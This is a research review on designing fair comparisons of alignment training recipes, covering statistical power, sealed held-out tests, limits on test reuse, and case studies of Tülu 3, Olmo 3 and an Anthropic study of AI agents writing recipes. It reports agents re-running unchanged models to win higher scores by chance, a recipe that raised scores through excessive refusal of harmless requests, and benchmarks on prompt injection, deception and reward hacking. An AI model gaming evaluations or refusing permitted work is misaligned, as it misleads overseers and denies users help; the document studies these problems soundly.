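Singh presents 2,164 as the number of questions needed for 80 per cent power in a two-sided equivalence test with no true difference. That number gives such a test only 60 per cent power, because the result can fail on either side, and reaching 80 per cent would take about 3,000 questions. The figure of 2,164 is right for a one-sided capability floor if the recipe does no harm. If the recipe truly lowers the score by one point, which the floor allows, only one point of the margin is left and the requirement quadruples to about 8,700.

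A small net change in a score can also hide many changes in individual answers. Singh compared two compressed versions of a Qwen model on 1,000 mathematics problems. Their accuracy differed by 0.58 points, but they disagreed on 17.7 per cent of the problems, and each was right on about half of those. For a capability floor, the group should therefore report how many answers went from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right.

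Another common check compares the two scores' confidence intervals and fails the model only if they don't overlap. With 200 questions and a score of 50 per cent, each 95 per cent interval extends 6.9 points either way, so the scores have to be about 14 points apart. A direct test of the difference can detect a smaller gap, because independent errors partly cancel and the standard error of the difference is only √2 times that of one score.

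| Check at 200 questions and 50 per cent accuracy | Smallest observed loss it catches |
|---|---|
| Two 95% intervals must not overlap | 14 points |
| Direct test, scores treated as independent | 10 points |
| Direct test on the same questions, a fifth of results changed | 6 points |

Chen, Wen and Kirchner used the overlap check and acknowledge that it misses any drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, all ten of their reported models scored lower than before training, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, but all ten still passed the check. If training had no effect, all ten scores would fall about one time in a thousand. The results share the same 200 prompts and some starting models, so the true chance is higher, but the pattern still points to a real loss that the check missed.

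The specimen plan should therefore say that "loses at most 2 points" refers to the largest loss in the confidence interval, not the observed loss. It should also account for the need to pass two floors. If the results are independent, a harmless recipe with an 80 per cent chance of passing each floor has only a 64 per cent chance of passing both. Planning each floor for 90 per cent power raises that to 81 per cent but requires 39 per cent more questions.

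## How is the final test kept sealed, and how often can it be opened?

In the sycophancy plan, a colleague holds 400 questions that nobody tuning the recipes has seen. The conclusions researchers can draw from these questions depend on how they differ from the development suite, because "held-out" can refer to three different kinds of test.

### Three kinds of held-out test

| Test | Sycophancy example | What it can detect | What it can miss |
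|---|---|---|---|
| New items from the same benchmark | More questions built from the same templates | Lucky choices among variants; memorised questions | A model that has learned the templates |
| A new benchmark for the same behaviour | Another team's questions, wording and judge | Training that suits one benchmark's style or judge | Dependence on a format that both benchmarks share |
| A new format or setting | A user who objects repeatedly in a long conversation | Behaviour that appears only in short exchanges | The cause of a low score, since the task may simply be harder |

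New items are the easiest to get, because the group can set some aside before tuning. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) tested 3,520 rules for cutting a model's reasoning short once its answer stops changing. On the training problems, 478 rules met at least one target for saving tokens without losing much accuracy, but none did on other problems from the same benchmarks.

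A recipe fitted to a benchmark's style will also do well on new items in that style, so detecting the problem requires a different benchmark. The developers of the open models Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 kept whole suites unseen for this purpose. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) reports a failure of this kind in a looped language model, which passes its input through the same layers several times and can stop early to save computing time. A small trained classifier decided when to stop, and the plan allowed it to lower accuracy by one percentage point. It lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.6 points on sealed questions from three benchmarks used in development, and by 0.7 and 3.3 points on two benchmarks not used in development.

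Pagadala could not say why, because both the content and the format had changed. The two new benchmarks gave the model no worked examples, while most of the development benchmarks did. The sycophancy plan has the same weakness, because its sealed test uses new questions and new forms of social pressure. If recipe B's lead shrinks from eight points to two, the eight points may have been luck, or the recipe may work only against the kind of objection in its training data. A second sealed set, with new questions and the old kind of objection, would help distinguish these explanations. The plan should list it as a secondary result so that one score still decides the comparison.

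### Keeping the questions out of reach

The simplest way to keep the test sealed is to have a custodian, here the colleague, store the questions in an account that the group can't open. If a coding agent does some of the tuning, the colleague has to keep the agent out of the account too.

When the final models are ready, the group should send the weights to the colleague instead of asking for the questions. The colleague runs the models and returns the scores. The colleague needs hardware that can run a 7B model, and bugs are harder to find because the group can't read the answers. A rehearsal with practice questions in the same file format would catch many of these bugs, including the unreadable answers that Xu and Chen traced to a short token limit.

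Encryption protects a stored file from web crawlers and accidental opening, as long as the colleague keeps the key. A canary string, a long random string placed in every test file, helps if the file leaks. Developers can remove files with the string from their training data, and researchers can check whether a model can complete it, which would suggest that the model was trained on the file. A canary doesn't help if developers don't look for it or if somebody copies the questions without it.

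After the study, the colleague must either publish the questions, so that readers can check them against the hash in the plan, or keep them secret for another comparison.

### Scripts that open a test once

Software can also enforce a single opening. Two studies from 2026 describe how they did this, though neither concerns alignment.

Pagadala's test had 8,517 questions. Before reading any results, the script checked the hashes of the plan, the chosen settings, the classifier and the code against the frozen versions. It would stop if it found a marker file, a report or a record of a failed attempt from an earlier run. It then created the marker file before reading the model's stored answers. When Pagadala later started the script again by mistake, it found the marker and stopped without rereading the test.

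The study compared the trained classifier with the model's built-in stopping method on a sealed test, but which one saved more computing still depended on the rule for choosing their settings. Under the primary rule, the classifier saved more, by 5.3 per cent of the full budget. Under another rule listed in the plan, it saved 2.2 per cent less than the built-in method.

Modgil (2026), in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, trained small networks on simulated fluid flow in three studies. For the first, only a promise in the protocol limited the test sets to a single use. For the other two, the loading code opened a set only if the frozen evaluation script was running and the preregistration was on record and unmodified. Modgil also recorded a hash of every trained model beforehand. When a question later arose about whether one model would have passed without a certain processing step, Modgil investigated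 with exploration data rather than rerun the model on the used test set.

The second study shows why a final test needs newly trained models as well as unseen data. Modgil predicted that an extra training term would lower a particular correlation by at least 0.20 in each of two kinds of network. On the same sealed data, the drop for one kind was 0.26 in the runs that the idea came from but only 0.15 in three new runs. The sycophancy group should therefore train its final models with seeds it never used while tuning.

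Each paper has a single author, who used software for much of what a custodian would do. The software guards against mistakes and temptation, but whoever controls the computer can delete a marker file. Pagadala's questions also came from public benchmarks, so they may have been in the model's pretraining data. Modgil could generate fresh test data with a simulator, but people usually have to write or check the questions for an alignment test.

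### Questions sent to a hosted model

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers. If the sycophancy group uses one as the judge, every sealed question goes to the provider along with the answer. Encrypting the file doesn't help, because the judge needs the plain text.

This leak doesn't distort the current comparison, since the group has already finished training both recipes. It could distort later ones if the provider keeps the requests and trains on them, because a future judge, starting checkpoint or set of synthetic conversations may then reflect the test. A leak before tuning is more serious, so the colleague shouldn't use a hosted model to draft the sealed questions, and the group should check agreement between its two judges on practice questions only.

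The colleague can avoid the problem by running an open model as the judge on their own machine. If only a hosted judge is accurate enough, the colleague can ask for terms that forbid the provider from keeping the requests, but can't easily verify that the provider complies. It is safer to treat the test as used up once the grading is done.

### One opening for many models

Opening a test once doesn't mean scoring only one model. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give a bound on the error for k models that researchers fix before seeing any score on the test. For one model and n independent questions, the probability that the score misses the true rate by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2ε²n). The probability that at least one of k scores misses by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this equal to δ, the risk the group will accept, and solving for ε gives:

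ε = √(ln(2k/δ)/(2n))

With two models, 1,000 questions and a 5 per cent risk, the bound is 4.7 points. The table gives the bound for other cases at the same risk. The sycophancy comparison includes ten final models and the starting checkpoint, eleven models in all.

| Models fixed in advance | 400 questions | 1,000 questions | 4,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| 11 | 8.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
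| 100 | 10.2 | 6.4 | 3.2 |

Because the number of models, k, is inside a logarithm, scoring 100 models instead of two widens the margin of error by less than two percentage points on a 1,000-question test. The group can therefore test all eleven models together with little loss of precision.

The bound is conservative because it holds no matter how similar the models are. It applies to each score separately, so the error in one model's lead over another could be twice the bound. For two particular models whose results differ on 200 of 1,000 questions, the paired calculation gives a 95 per cent interval of only about 2.8 points on either side of the lead.

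### Choosing the next model after seeing a score

Suppose recipe B scores lower than the group hoped, so the group changes the recipe's training data and has the colleague score the new model. The formula no longer applies, even if k includes the extra model, because the group chose the new model partly based on how the previous one did on these same questions.

Blum and Hardt demonstrate the problem with an attack on a test of yes-or-no questions. The attacker submits random answer sheets, keeps those that score at least 50 per cent, and combines them by majority vote. On average, the kept sheets fit this test slightly better than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 400 questions and 400 random sheets, the combined sheet should score about 71 per cent, although it would get only 50 per cent on new questions. That gap of about 21 points exceeds the 11-point bound that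 would apply to 401 models fixed in advance.

One way to repair the bound is to count every model the group might have submitted. A score on 400 questions can take 401 values, so the first score could lead to 401 different second models, each of which could lead to 401 third models, and so on. For six models submitted in turn, this raises the bound from 8.3 points to 20.5. If the colleague reports only whether each model reached a preset mark, each report has two possible results, and the bound is 9.9 points. A group that has to reuse a test should therefore ask for as little information as it needs.

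### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

The Ladder applies this idea to a competition leaderboard. It publishes an entrant's new score, rounded to a multiple of a set margin, only if that score beats the entrant's previous best by at least the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. The best score can therefore rise only a limited number of times, which limits how many different histories of feedback the entrant can receive.

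Blum and Hardt prove that after k submissions to a test of n questions, the published best score will, with high probability, differ from the true best by at most a constant multiple of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whatever strategy the entrant uses. They also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than a constant multiple of √(log(k)/n). For a small test, their guarantee is too weak to be useful. With 20 submissions, 1,000 questions and a 5 per cent risk that the bound fails, it allows an error of about 30 points even with the best choice of margin.

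In practice, the Ladder can do much better than that. Blum and Hardt's version for real contests requires an improvement of at least one standard error, and showed only a small bias when they simulated the attack. But *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness that causes severe overfitting when the sample is small. Entrants can also weaken the protection by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder also hides the score of any model that doesn't improve on the best so far, which is a drawback for comparing recipes.

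*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes an algorithm called Thresholdout, which compares a model's score on open data with its score on the sealed data. If the two are close, it returns the open score, so the researcher learns only that the two scores are close. If the gap exceeds a threshold that includes some random noise, it returns the sealed score, also with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, the algorithm stops returning scores.

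With enough sealed data, the method guarantees that all answers before the budget runs out will probably be within a chosen tolerance of the truth, however the researcher picks the models. The number of models can grow exponentially with the number of sealed questions, as long as the number of overfitted models grows more slowly than the square of the number of questions.

To score 20 models to within five points at a 5 per cent risk, with a budget of one, the theorem requires about 4.5 million questions. Thresholdout may work with far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will work with a few hundred. Thresholdout would also suit the sycophancy test badly, because new forms of social pressure should produce different scores from the development suite even without overfitting, and those differences would use up the budget.

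For a test of this size, the group should open it once and write new questions for the next comparison.

### How much harm has reuse done?

The bounds describe the worst case, and researchers have reused some tests for years with less damage than the bounds allow. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) closely followed the original procedures to collect new test images for two heavily used image-recognition benchmarks, 2,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. When they tested existing models on the new images, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

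The drops were too large to be chance, so either the models had overfitted to the old images or the new images were harder. Recht and colleagues reasoned that later models had been through more rounds of tuning against the same test, so if overfitting explained the drops, gains on the old images should have produced smaller gains on the new ones. Instead, each point gained on the old test corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

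On CIFAR-10, part of this pattern is probably a ceiling effect. The best model lost fewer points than an older one mainly because it made so few errors to begin with. Its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6 to 4.5 per cent, while the older model's roughly doubled, from 11.5 to 22.5 per cent. The models' stable ranking is better evidence, but we can infer little from it about very small leads. On ImageNet, the models in first and fourth place were 0.4 points apart on the old images and tied at 72.2 per cent on the new ones.

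The competition platform Kaggle offers another check, because it shows entrants their scores on one part of a test and bases the final ranking on another. In a contest to predict photo quality, Blum and Hardt found little overfitting after almost 1,800 submissions. They suggest that entrants who only check whether a new version scores well above their previous best are in effect using the Ladder.

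Other contests went less well. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that in a contest on detecting the Higgs boson, the team that led the public ranking had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it finished eighth. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) describes a drastic change between public and private rankings in the M5 forecasting contest, though the rankings may also have changed because the future differed from the past. In *MS MARCO* (2021), a study of a text-search leaderboard, the top entry came third or fourth on average on private queries, but there were only 45 of them, so this could be chance.

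Overfitting is a particular concern with very small tests. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), ARC Prize, a contest built on abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. Its organisers acknowledged the risk.

### Why alignment recipes may be different

None of these studies tested alignment recipes. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), an earlier replication, also found no sign of overfitting to the test set, but it listed language modelling among the tasks that still needed checking.

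The main reason for doubt is the training data. Image researchers working on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet mostly trained on the same fixed images, so the test influenced their models mainly through the choice of design and settings. An alignment team also writes or generates its training data, often with particular benchmarks in mind. By reading the development suite once, the team can learn which topics and objections to cover in thousands of conversations. The bounds on reuse don't limit this, because they cover only what researchers learn from scores.

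A replication like Recht and colleagues' could miss the resulting distortion, because its new questions would share the benchmark's style. A better check would be to score many existing models on a popular alignment benchmark, on new questions of the same kind, and on an independent benchmark for the same behaviour. If the models kept their ranking on the new questions but not on the independent benchmark, a likely explanation would be training data tailored to the popular benchmark, though the two benchmarks might also measure somewhat different things.

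## Which published studies come closest to the full design?

Two projects implemented much of the design. The Tülu 3 team kept a suite of benchmarks unseen until it had finished its models. In a 2026 Anthropic study, AI agents invented recipes for fixed starting models, with a fixed training time for each recipe and a final test that was not used in the search. Neither team reports a registered plan stating what result would count as a win.

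### Tülu 3's two suites

The Allen Institute for AI created Tülu 3 to show openly how a pretrained model becomes an assistant. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) started from pretrained Llama 3.1 models, listed the skills they wanted to improve, and divided the benchmarks for each skill into two suites.

| Skill | Development suite | Unseen suite |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU, PopQA, TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro, GPQA |
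| Reasoning | BigBench-Hard, DROP | AGIEval English |
| Mathematics | MATH, GSM8K | DeepMind Mathematics |
| Coding | HumanEval, HumanEval+ | BigCodeBench |
| Instruction following | IFEval, AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval-OOD, HREF |
| Safety | Average of six benchmarks | None |

The team chose its data, algorithms and hyperparameters without looking at any scores on the unseen suite.

The empty cell for safety is the most serious gap for alignment. Tülu 3's final 8B model scored 85.5 on the six safety benchmarks, against 75.2 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta trained from the same pretrained model. But two of the six benchmarks come from the same projects as 100,000 of Tülu 3's training prompts, and a classifier from one of those projects, WildGuard, graded all six. Tülu 3 led by 12 and 13 points on the two related benchmarks and by 1 to 17 points on the other four. The related training prompts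 therefore can't explain the whole lead, though grading with WildGuard might have helped Tülu 3 on every benchmark. An unseen safety test with a different grader would have addressed both doubts.

### Prompts designed separately

Lambert and colleagues designed the unseen suite's prompts separately rather than reusing the development suite's prompting style. They aimed to ask questions as a user would. The prompts give clear instructions and state the answer format, but don't present worked examples as earlier turns of a conversation. The team tested them on older models, so Tülu 3's answers could not influence the wording.

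The choice of prompt can matter more than the choice of model. On DeepMind Mathematics, a Tülu 2 model scored 21.7 per cent with worked examples and Gemma 2 9B scored 18.0. With plain instructions, the Tülu 2 model fell to 13.6 and Gemma rose to 45.9. A recipe tuned with only one prompting style could look good because it suits that style, and independently designed prompts can expose this. But when a score drops on the unseen suite, the new questions, the new prompts or both could be the cause.

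### Removing test questions from the training data

Lambert and colleagues also searched their training prompts for test questions, a step known as decontamination. They counted a test question as overlapping if more than half its tokens belonged to eight-token sequences that also appeared in a single training prompt. They treated a training dataset as contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2 per cent of the questions in any benchmark.

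They dropped every dataset that was contaminated with unseen benchmarks. If a dataset was contaminated only with development benchmarks and dropping it would have noticeably hurt the model, they removed just the matching examples. These made up 11.3 per cent of one mathematics dataset. Successive rounds of decontamination slightly lowered the average development score.

This search covers only the data that the team added, because Meta has not released Llama's pretraining data. It also looks for shared wording, so it can't detect new examples written to match a benchmark's specification. Tülu 3's training data included nearly 30,000 such examples.

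### IFEval and IFEval-OOD

IFEval tests whether models follow instructions that software can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. The instructions cover 25 types of constraint, and Lambert and colleagues had GPT-4o write 29,980 training examples covering the same 25. To find out whether models trained on this data could also follow constraints outside those 25 types, they built IFEval-OOD ("out of distribution"), which has 52 other constraints. One requires an emoji at the end of every sentence, and another requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet.

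The final 8B model scored 82.4 per cent on IFEval and 24.3 on IFEval-OOD, and the 70B model scored 83.2 and 27.8. Lambert and colleagues conclude that models generally overfit to IFEval, since the other models they tested show a similar gap. The gap alone is weak evidence of overfitting, because the new constraints may be harder.

Their experiments with parts of the training data removed are more convincing. They reran the 8B model's SFT stage once without its mathematics data and once without its "persona" data. The persona data consists of examples that a language model wrote from the viewpoints of many imagined people, and it includes the 29,980 instruction-following examples.

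| Data removed | Change on development benchmark | Change on unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH: −8.0 | DeepMind Mathematics: −9.0 |
| Persona | IFEval: −19.2 | IFEval-OOD: +0.4 |

The mathematics data helped just as much on the unseen benchmark as on the development one. The persona data raised the IFEval score by 19 points but had no measurable effect on the new constraints in IFEval-OOD. If IFEval-OOD has about five prompts per constraint, the standard error of the difference on that benchmark is at most about 3.4 points, so a small benefit could have been missed, but a 19-point benefit would have been detected.

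Later training carried over better. DPO raised the 8B model's score by 8.3 points on IFEval and 6.3 on IFEval-OOD, so the problem lay mainly in one dataset rather than in all the team's work on instruction following. The pattern reversed in mathematics, where the 70B model gained 9.3 points on MATH between SFT and the final version but only 0.1 on DeepMind Mathematics. Lambert and colleagues suspect this is because MATH often expects answers in LaTeX, a typesetting notation, and their models used it elsewhere unprompted, which could cause errors in the code that extracts the answer.

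### A ranking that reversed

Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tülu 3 start from the same pretrained models, so their training recipes can be compared. The table's development average excludes safety because the unseen suite has no safety test.

| Model | Development average, without safety | Unseen average |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 63.2 | 34.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 61.8 | 36.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 75.1 | 47.2 |
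| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 73.9 | 51.3 |

Tülu 3 beat Llama at both sizes on the benchmarks its developers had tuned against but trailed it at both sizes on the unseen suite, so a reader who saw only the development scores would have picked the wrong winner. Lambert and colleagues say that their recipe generalises well, and it did beat Hermes 3, a third recipe from the same starting point, on the unseen suite at both sizes.

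The choice of seed contributed to Tülu 3's lead over Llama on the development suite. The team trained the 70B model's SFT stage with three seeds, which averaged 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6 on that suite, and kept the best run. That run scored 1.1 points above the mean of the three, and Tülu 3's final lead was 1.2 points.

Lambert and colleagues point out that most of the benchmarks in the unseen comparison were public, so Meta may have used them while developing Llama. The grading of HREF, a test of open-ended instructions, could also favour Llama, because the judge was Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The team picked that judge because it agreed best with human raters, but it may still give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. Tülu 3 8B beat Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 34.5 to 24.2 on AlpacaEval 2 but lost by 38.5 to 32.7 on HREF.

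### Olmo 3 and IFBench

Several of the same researchers later worked on *Olmo 3*. The institute trained its own base models for it, so Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) could check for contamination all the way back to pretraining. For a set of models trained with reinforcement learning alone, they removed prompts that overlapped with the pretraining data. They cite work suggesting that if a model has already seen the test questions, training it with meaningless rewards can raise its score as much as training it with correct ones.

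Some benchmarks changed roles between the two projects. Tülu 3 had BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, in its development suite and kept GPQA and AGIEval English unseen. Olmo 3's post-training suite includes all three. A benchmark is unseen only for a particular project, because a team that has published its GPQA scores knows where its recipe is weak and can work on that weakness in the next one.

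Olmo 3's results also include IFBench, a newer test of precise instruction following. Five of the models score almost the same on IFEval but very differently on IFBench.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 93.8 | 68.1 |
| K2-V2 Instruct 70B | 85.3 | 57.7 |
| Qwen 3 VL Think 32B | 85.5 | 55.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 86.5 | 37.3 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct 32B | 85.8 | 36.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.4 | 31.3 |

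The last five models are within 1.2 points of each other on IFEval but span 26 points on IFBench. This could be because some developers trained for IFEval's specific constraints, as Tülu 3's developers did, or because IFEval has become too easy to distinguish between good models. The scores therefore support overfitting as an explanation but don't prove it. Olmo 3.1's lead on IFBench may also reflect overfitting, because Ettinger and colleagues include IFBench in their post-training suite.

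### Recipes written by AI agents

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe the Anthropic study that scores recipes by the share of headroom they close. They picked ten kinds of misbehaviour and assigned each an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters that had plenty of room to improve. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent could see what the other four had tried. It would read the literature, propose a recipe, train the model on one GPU for about 30 minutes and receive its scores.

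Before training, the agent had to write a short paper describing the recipe's objective, data and settings, with no results. The system froze the paper so the agent could not change its explanation to fit the outcome. Another model compared the paper with the code and rejected the recipe if they differed in any way that mattered. This resembles the second form that Hofman and colleagues propose, though the agent didn't have to predict a score.

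The agents knew the names of the three to five benchmarks they were optimising for, but never saw the questions. Another benchmark for each failure stayed hidden in a separate user account that only the evaluation software could read. The agents proposed 1,601 recipes in total.

| Failure | Recipes proposed | Headroom closed by the best recipe | What was new in the hidden benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
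| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% | Choices in text adventures |
| Deception | 162 | 82% | A different incentive to deceive |
| Prompt injection | 149 | 79% | An agent that uses tools |
| Jailbreaks | 150 | 67% | An unfamiliar kind of jailbreak |
| Social bias | 169 | 60% | Scenes with two people |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% | Another regulation, same benchmark |
| Power seeking | 125 | 41% | Other games, same benchmark |
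| Hallucination | 200 | 40% | Checking summaries |
| Concealing uncertainty | 177 | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 216 | 26% | A new dataset with repeated pushback |

Each percentage is the highest of many development scores, so it overstates how well the recipe works. On the hidden benchmarks, the top recipe for each failure still did better than the untrained model.

### The hidden benchmark and the audits

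For each failure, Chen and colleagues took the leading recipes and chose the one with the best hidden benchmark score to examine further. This turned the hidden benchmark from a final test into a validation set, as they acknowledge. The resulting bias is probably small, since they were choosing among about three recipes. If three recipes were equally good and the benchmark had 200 questions, picking the best would overstate its score by about three points.

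A bigger concern is that a single hidden benchmark can make a recipe seem to work generally when it doesn't, as happened in one of their side experiments. They gave a team of agents only one development benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading. The winning recipe closed 71 per cent of the headroom on that benchmark, but −12 and 2 per cent on two others that the main study used for development. Yet it closed 69 per cent on InjecAgent, the hidden benchmark for this failure.

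The final test was Petri, an auditing tool in which one model writes scenarios and talks to the model under test, and a judge scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge. Models trained with the chosen recipes scored better than the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length. For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited lower-ranked recipes, using 100 conversations per recipe.

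| Failure | Untrained model | Middle-ranked recipe | Chosen recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

For deception, the top-ranked recipe did not do detectably better in the audit than the one from the middle of the ranking. On the audit's 1-to-10 scale, the chosen recipe closed 28 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 82 per cent on the development benchmarks. For prompt injection, the figures were 86 per cent in the audit and 79 per cent on the benchmarks. The scales measure different things, so these shares aren't strictly comparable, but they show that a high development score doesn't guarantee a large improvement in the audit. The lowest-ranked deception recipe in the audit made the model do worse there than before training, although its development score had risen slightly.

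### Agents against human researchers

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety contributed 30 recipes for seven of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours per recipe. Chen and colleagues implemented every recipe faithfully, trained it with three seeds and scored it on the same benchmarks. The agents' best recipe beat the best human one for all seven failures, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. On jailbreaks, the agents closed 67 per cent of the headroom and the best human recipe closed 10 per cent. On sycophancy, the agents closed 26 per cent and the best human recipe closed 12 per cent.

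The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat this as a direct comparison. By a rough calculation, a recipe's average share of headroom closed has a standard error of about 3.4 points on three benchmarks of 200 questions each that start at 40 per cent. If 150 recipes were equally good and their errors independent, the best would look about nine points better than it was. Luck of that size couldn't explain the lead on jailbreaks, but it could account for more than half of the 14-point lead on sycophancy.

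The two budgets were close in dollar terms. An agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, excluding computing time, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. But the study compared their results on the benchmarks that the agents had been optimising. Auditing the best human recipes with Petri as well would have shown whether the agents' lead held outside those benchmarks.

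Another experiment in the study comes much closer to a fair comparison. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas and 30 from whatever the agents chose, with the same models and rules for both groups. The two groups reached similar scores. This suggests that a person's choice of starting point made little difference, but it doesn't show that human ideas are worthless, since the agents in both groups could read the same published literature.

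### Floors that were too loose or that worked

The recipes for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination lowered IFEval scores by 9.5 to 12 points, losses that the main study's overlap check missed. The reward hacking recipe also passed the check, despite lowering school mathematics scores by 10 points. In the web version of the study, Chen and colleagues write that their recipes "largely" preserve general capability, which is a better description than the paper's unqualified "preserving".

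Two week-long runs on larger models, in which the agents tried to reduce ten failures at once, used a different floor. The rules excluded any recipe that made the model refuse harmless requests measurably more often. On GLM-4-32B, the best recipe that passed every check scored 21.6 out of 100. The highest-scoring recipe reached 48.0 and would have won without this floor, but it made the model less useful by causing it to refuse too many harmless requests. Excessive refusal was a factor in 69 of the 73 rejections.

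A separate monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 recipes in the main study for breaking the rules. In 26 of those cases, an agent had re-run an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance.

### An audit that became the target

Chen and colleagues then tried the method on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had been through only the first part of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. The best of more than 50 attempts used about 2,400 examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72 per cent for the released Claude Opus 4.8.

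In this experiment, the agent was trying to raise the Petri score, so the 65 per cent is a development score, the highest of more than 50 such scores. The study reports no result from a separate final test. The results for the two larger open models have the same problem, because the agents optimised Petri scores there too. Chen and colleagues caution that the result covers only the ten failures they measured and doesn't show that the model is as well aligned overall as the released one. An audit with a different judge and scenarios from another team would have been a suitable final test.

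### Verdict on each part of the design

Tülu 3 is the better example of how to build a final test, because its developers wrote separate prompts and a new benchmark aimed at a weakness they suspected in their own recipe. The Anthropic study controls the starting model and training time much better, and it has an unseen safety test, which Tülu 3 lacks.

| Part of the design | Tülu 3 | Anthropic's main study |
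|---|---|---|
| Plan registered in advance | None reported | Recipe descriptions frozen; no registered prediction or decision rule reported |
| Same starting checkpoint | Yes, against Llama 3.1 Instruct and Hermes 3 | Yes, one model for each failure |
| Fixed evaluation suite | Partly; the team adjusted some development scoring as it went | Yes, during each search |
| Scores before and after | Scores after each training stage | Yes |
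| Equal tuning | No; rivals' budgets unknown | Equal training time per recipe, but about 150 attempts against single human ideas |
| Several seeds | Yes for SFT, but only the best run kept | Three for human ideas; one run per attempt in the search |
| Primary metric | Simple average, with no rule for a win | Share of headroom closed, with no rule for a win |
| Capability floor | None | Yes, but it missed losses of up to 12 points |
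| Sealed final test | Yes, except for safety | Yes, the Petri audits, but not for the comparison with human ideas |

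## How much of the design do other published comparisons follow?

Five published comparisons, two from 2024 and three from 2026, suggest which parts of the frozen design researchers already use. These comparisons usually start every recipe from the same checkpoint and score that checkpoint before training. Only one reports a plan written before the results, and none follows the whole design.

### Eight criteria

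A comparison that followed the design would meet all of these criteria:

1. The researchers fixed the evaluation suite before tuning.
2. They made a dated public record of the plan.
3. Every recipe started from the same checkpoint.
4. Every recipe had an equal tuning budget.
5. They scored the starting checkpoint on the same tests.
6. No test score influenced their choice of data, settings or checkpoint.
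7. They trained each recipe with several seeds and reported the uncertainty.
8. They reported deviations from the plan.

Two of the studies compare DPO with PPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that PPO did better on dialogue, safety and programming. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also found that PPO did better, but by an average of only 0.7 points across 11 benchmarks.

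*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on factuality, safety, conciseness, proactivity (offering a constructive alternative when refusing) and diversity. No method led on all five. DPO and KTO were the most factual on unfamiliar data, PPO and DPO were the safest, and PPO best combined conciseness with proactivity.

*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026) compares models trained with nine recipes using GRPO, SFT or DPO. It tests whether a model follows a passage in the prompt that contradicts a fact it has memorised. DPO helped most, SFT on contradictory passages helped moderately and GRPO helped little.

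*Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether new preference data could teach a model to reply in the user's variety of English, such as African American English or Singlish.

In the table, "partly" means a study meets a criterion for only part of its comparison. "Not stated" means the step does not appear in the description of the setup, though the researchers may still have taken it.

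| Criterion | Xu and colleagues | Ivison and colleagues | Janiak and colleagues | Gupta and Gupta | Kou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suite fixed before tuning | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Partly | Yes |
| Dated public record | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Partly |
| Same starting checkpoint | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equal tuning budget | No | Not stated | Not stated | No | Yes |
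| Measured before training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Test untouched by selection | Not stated | No | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
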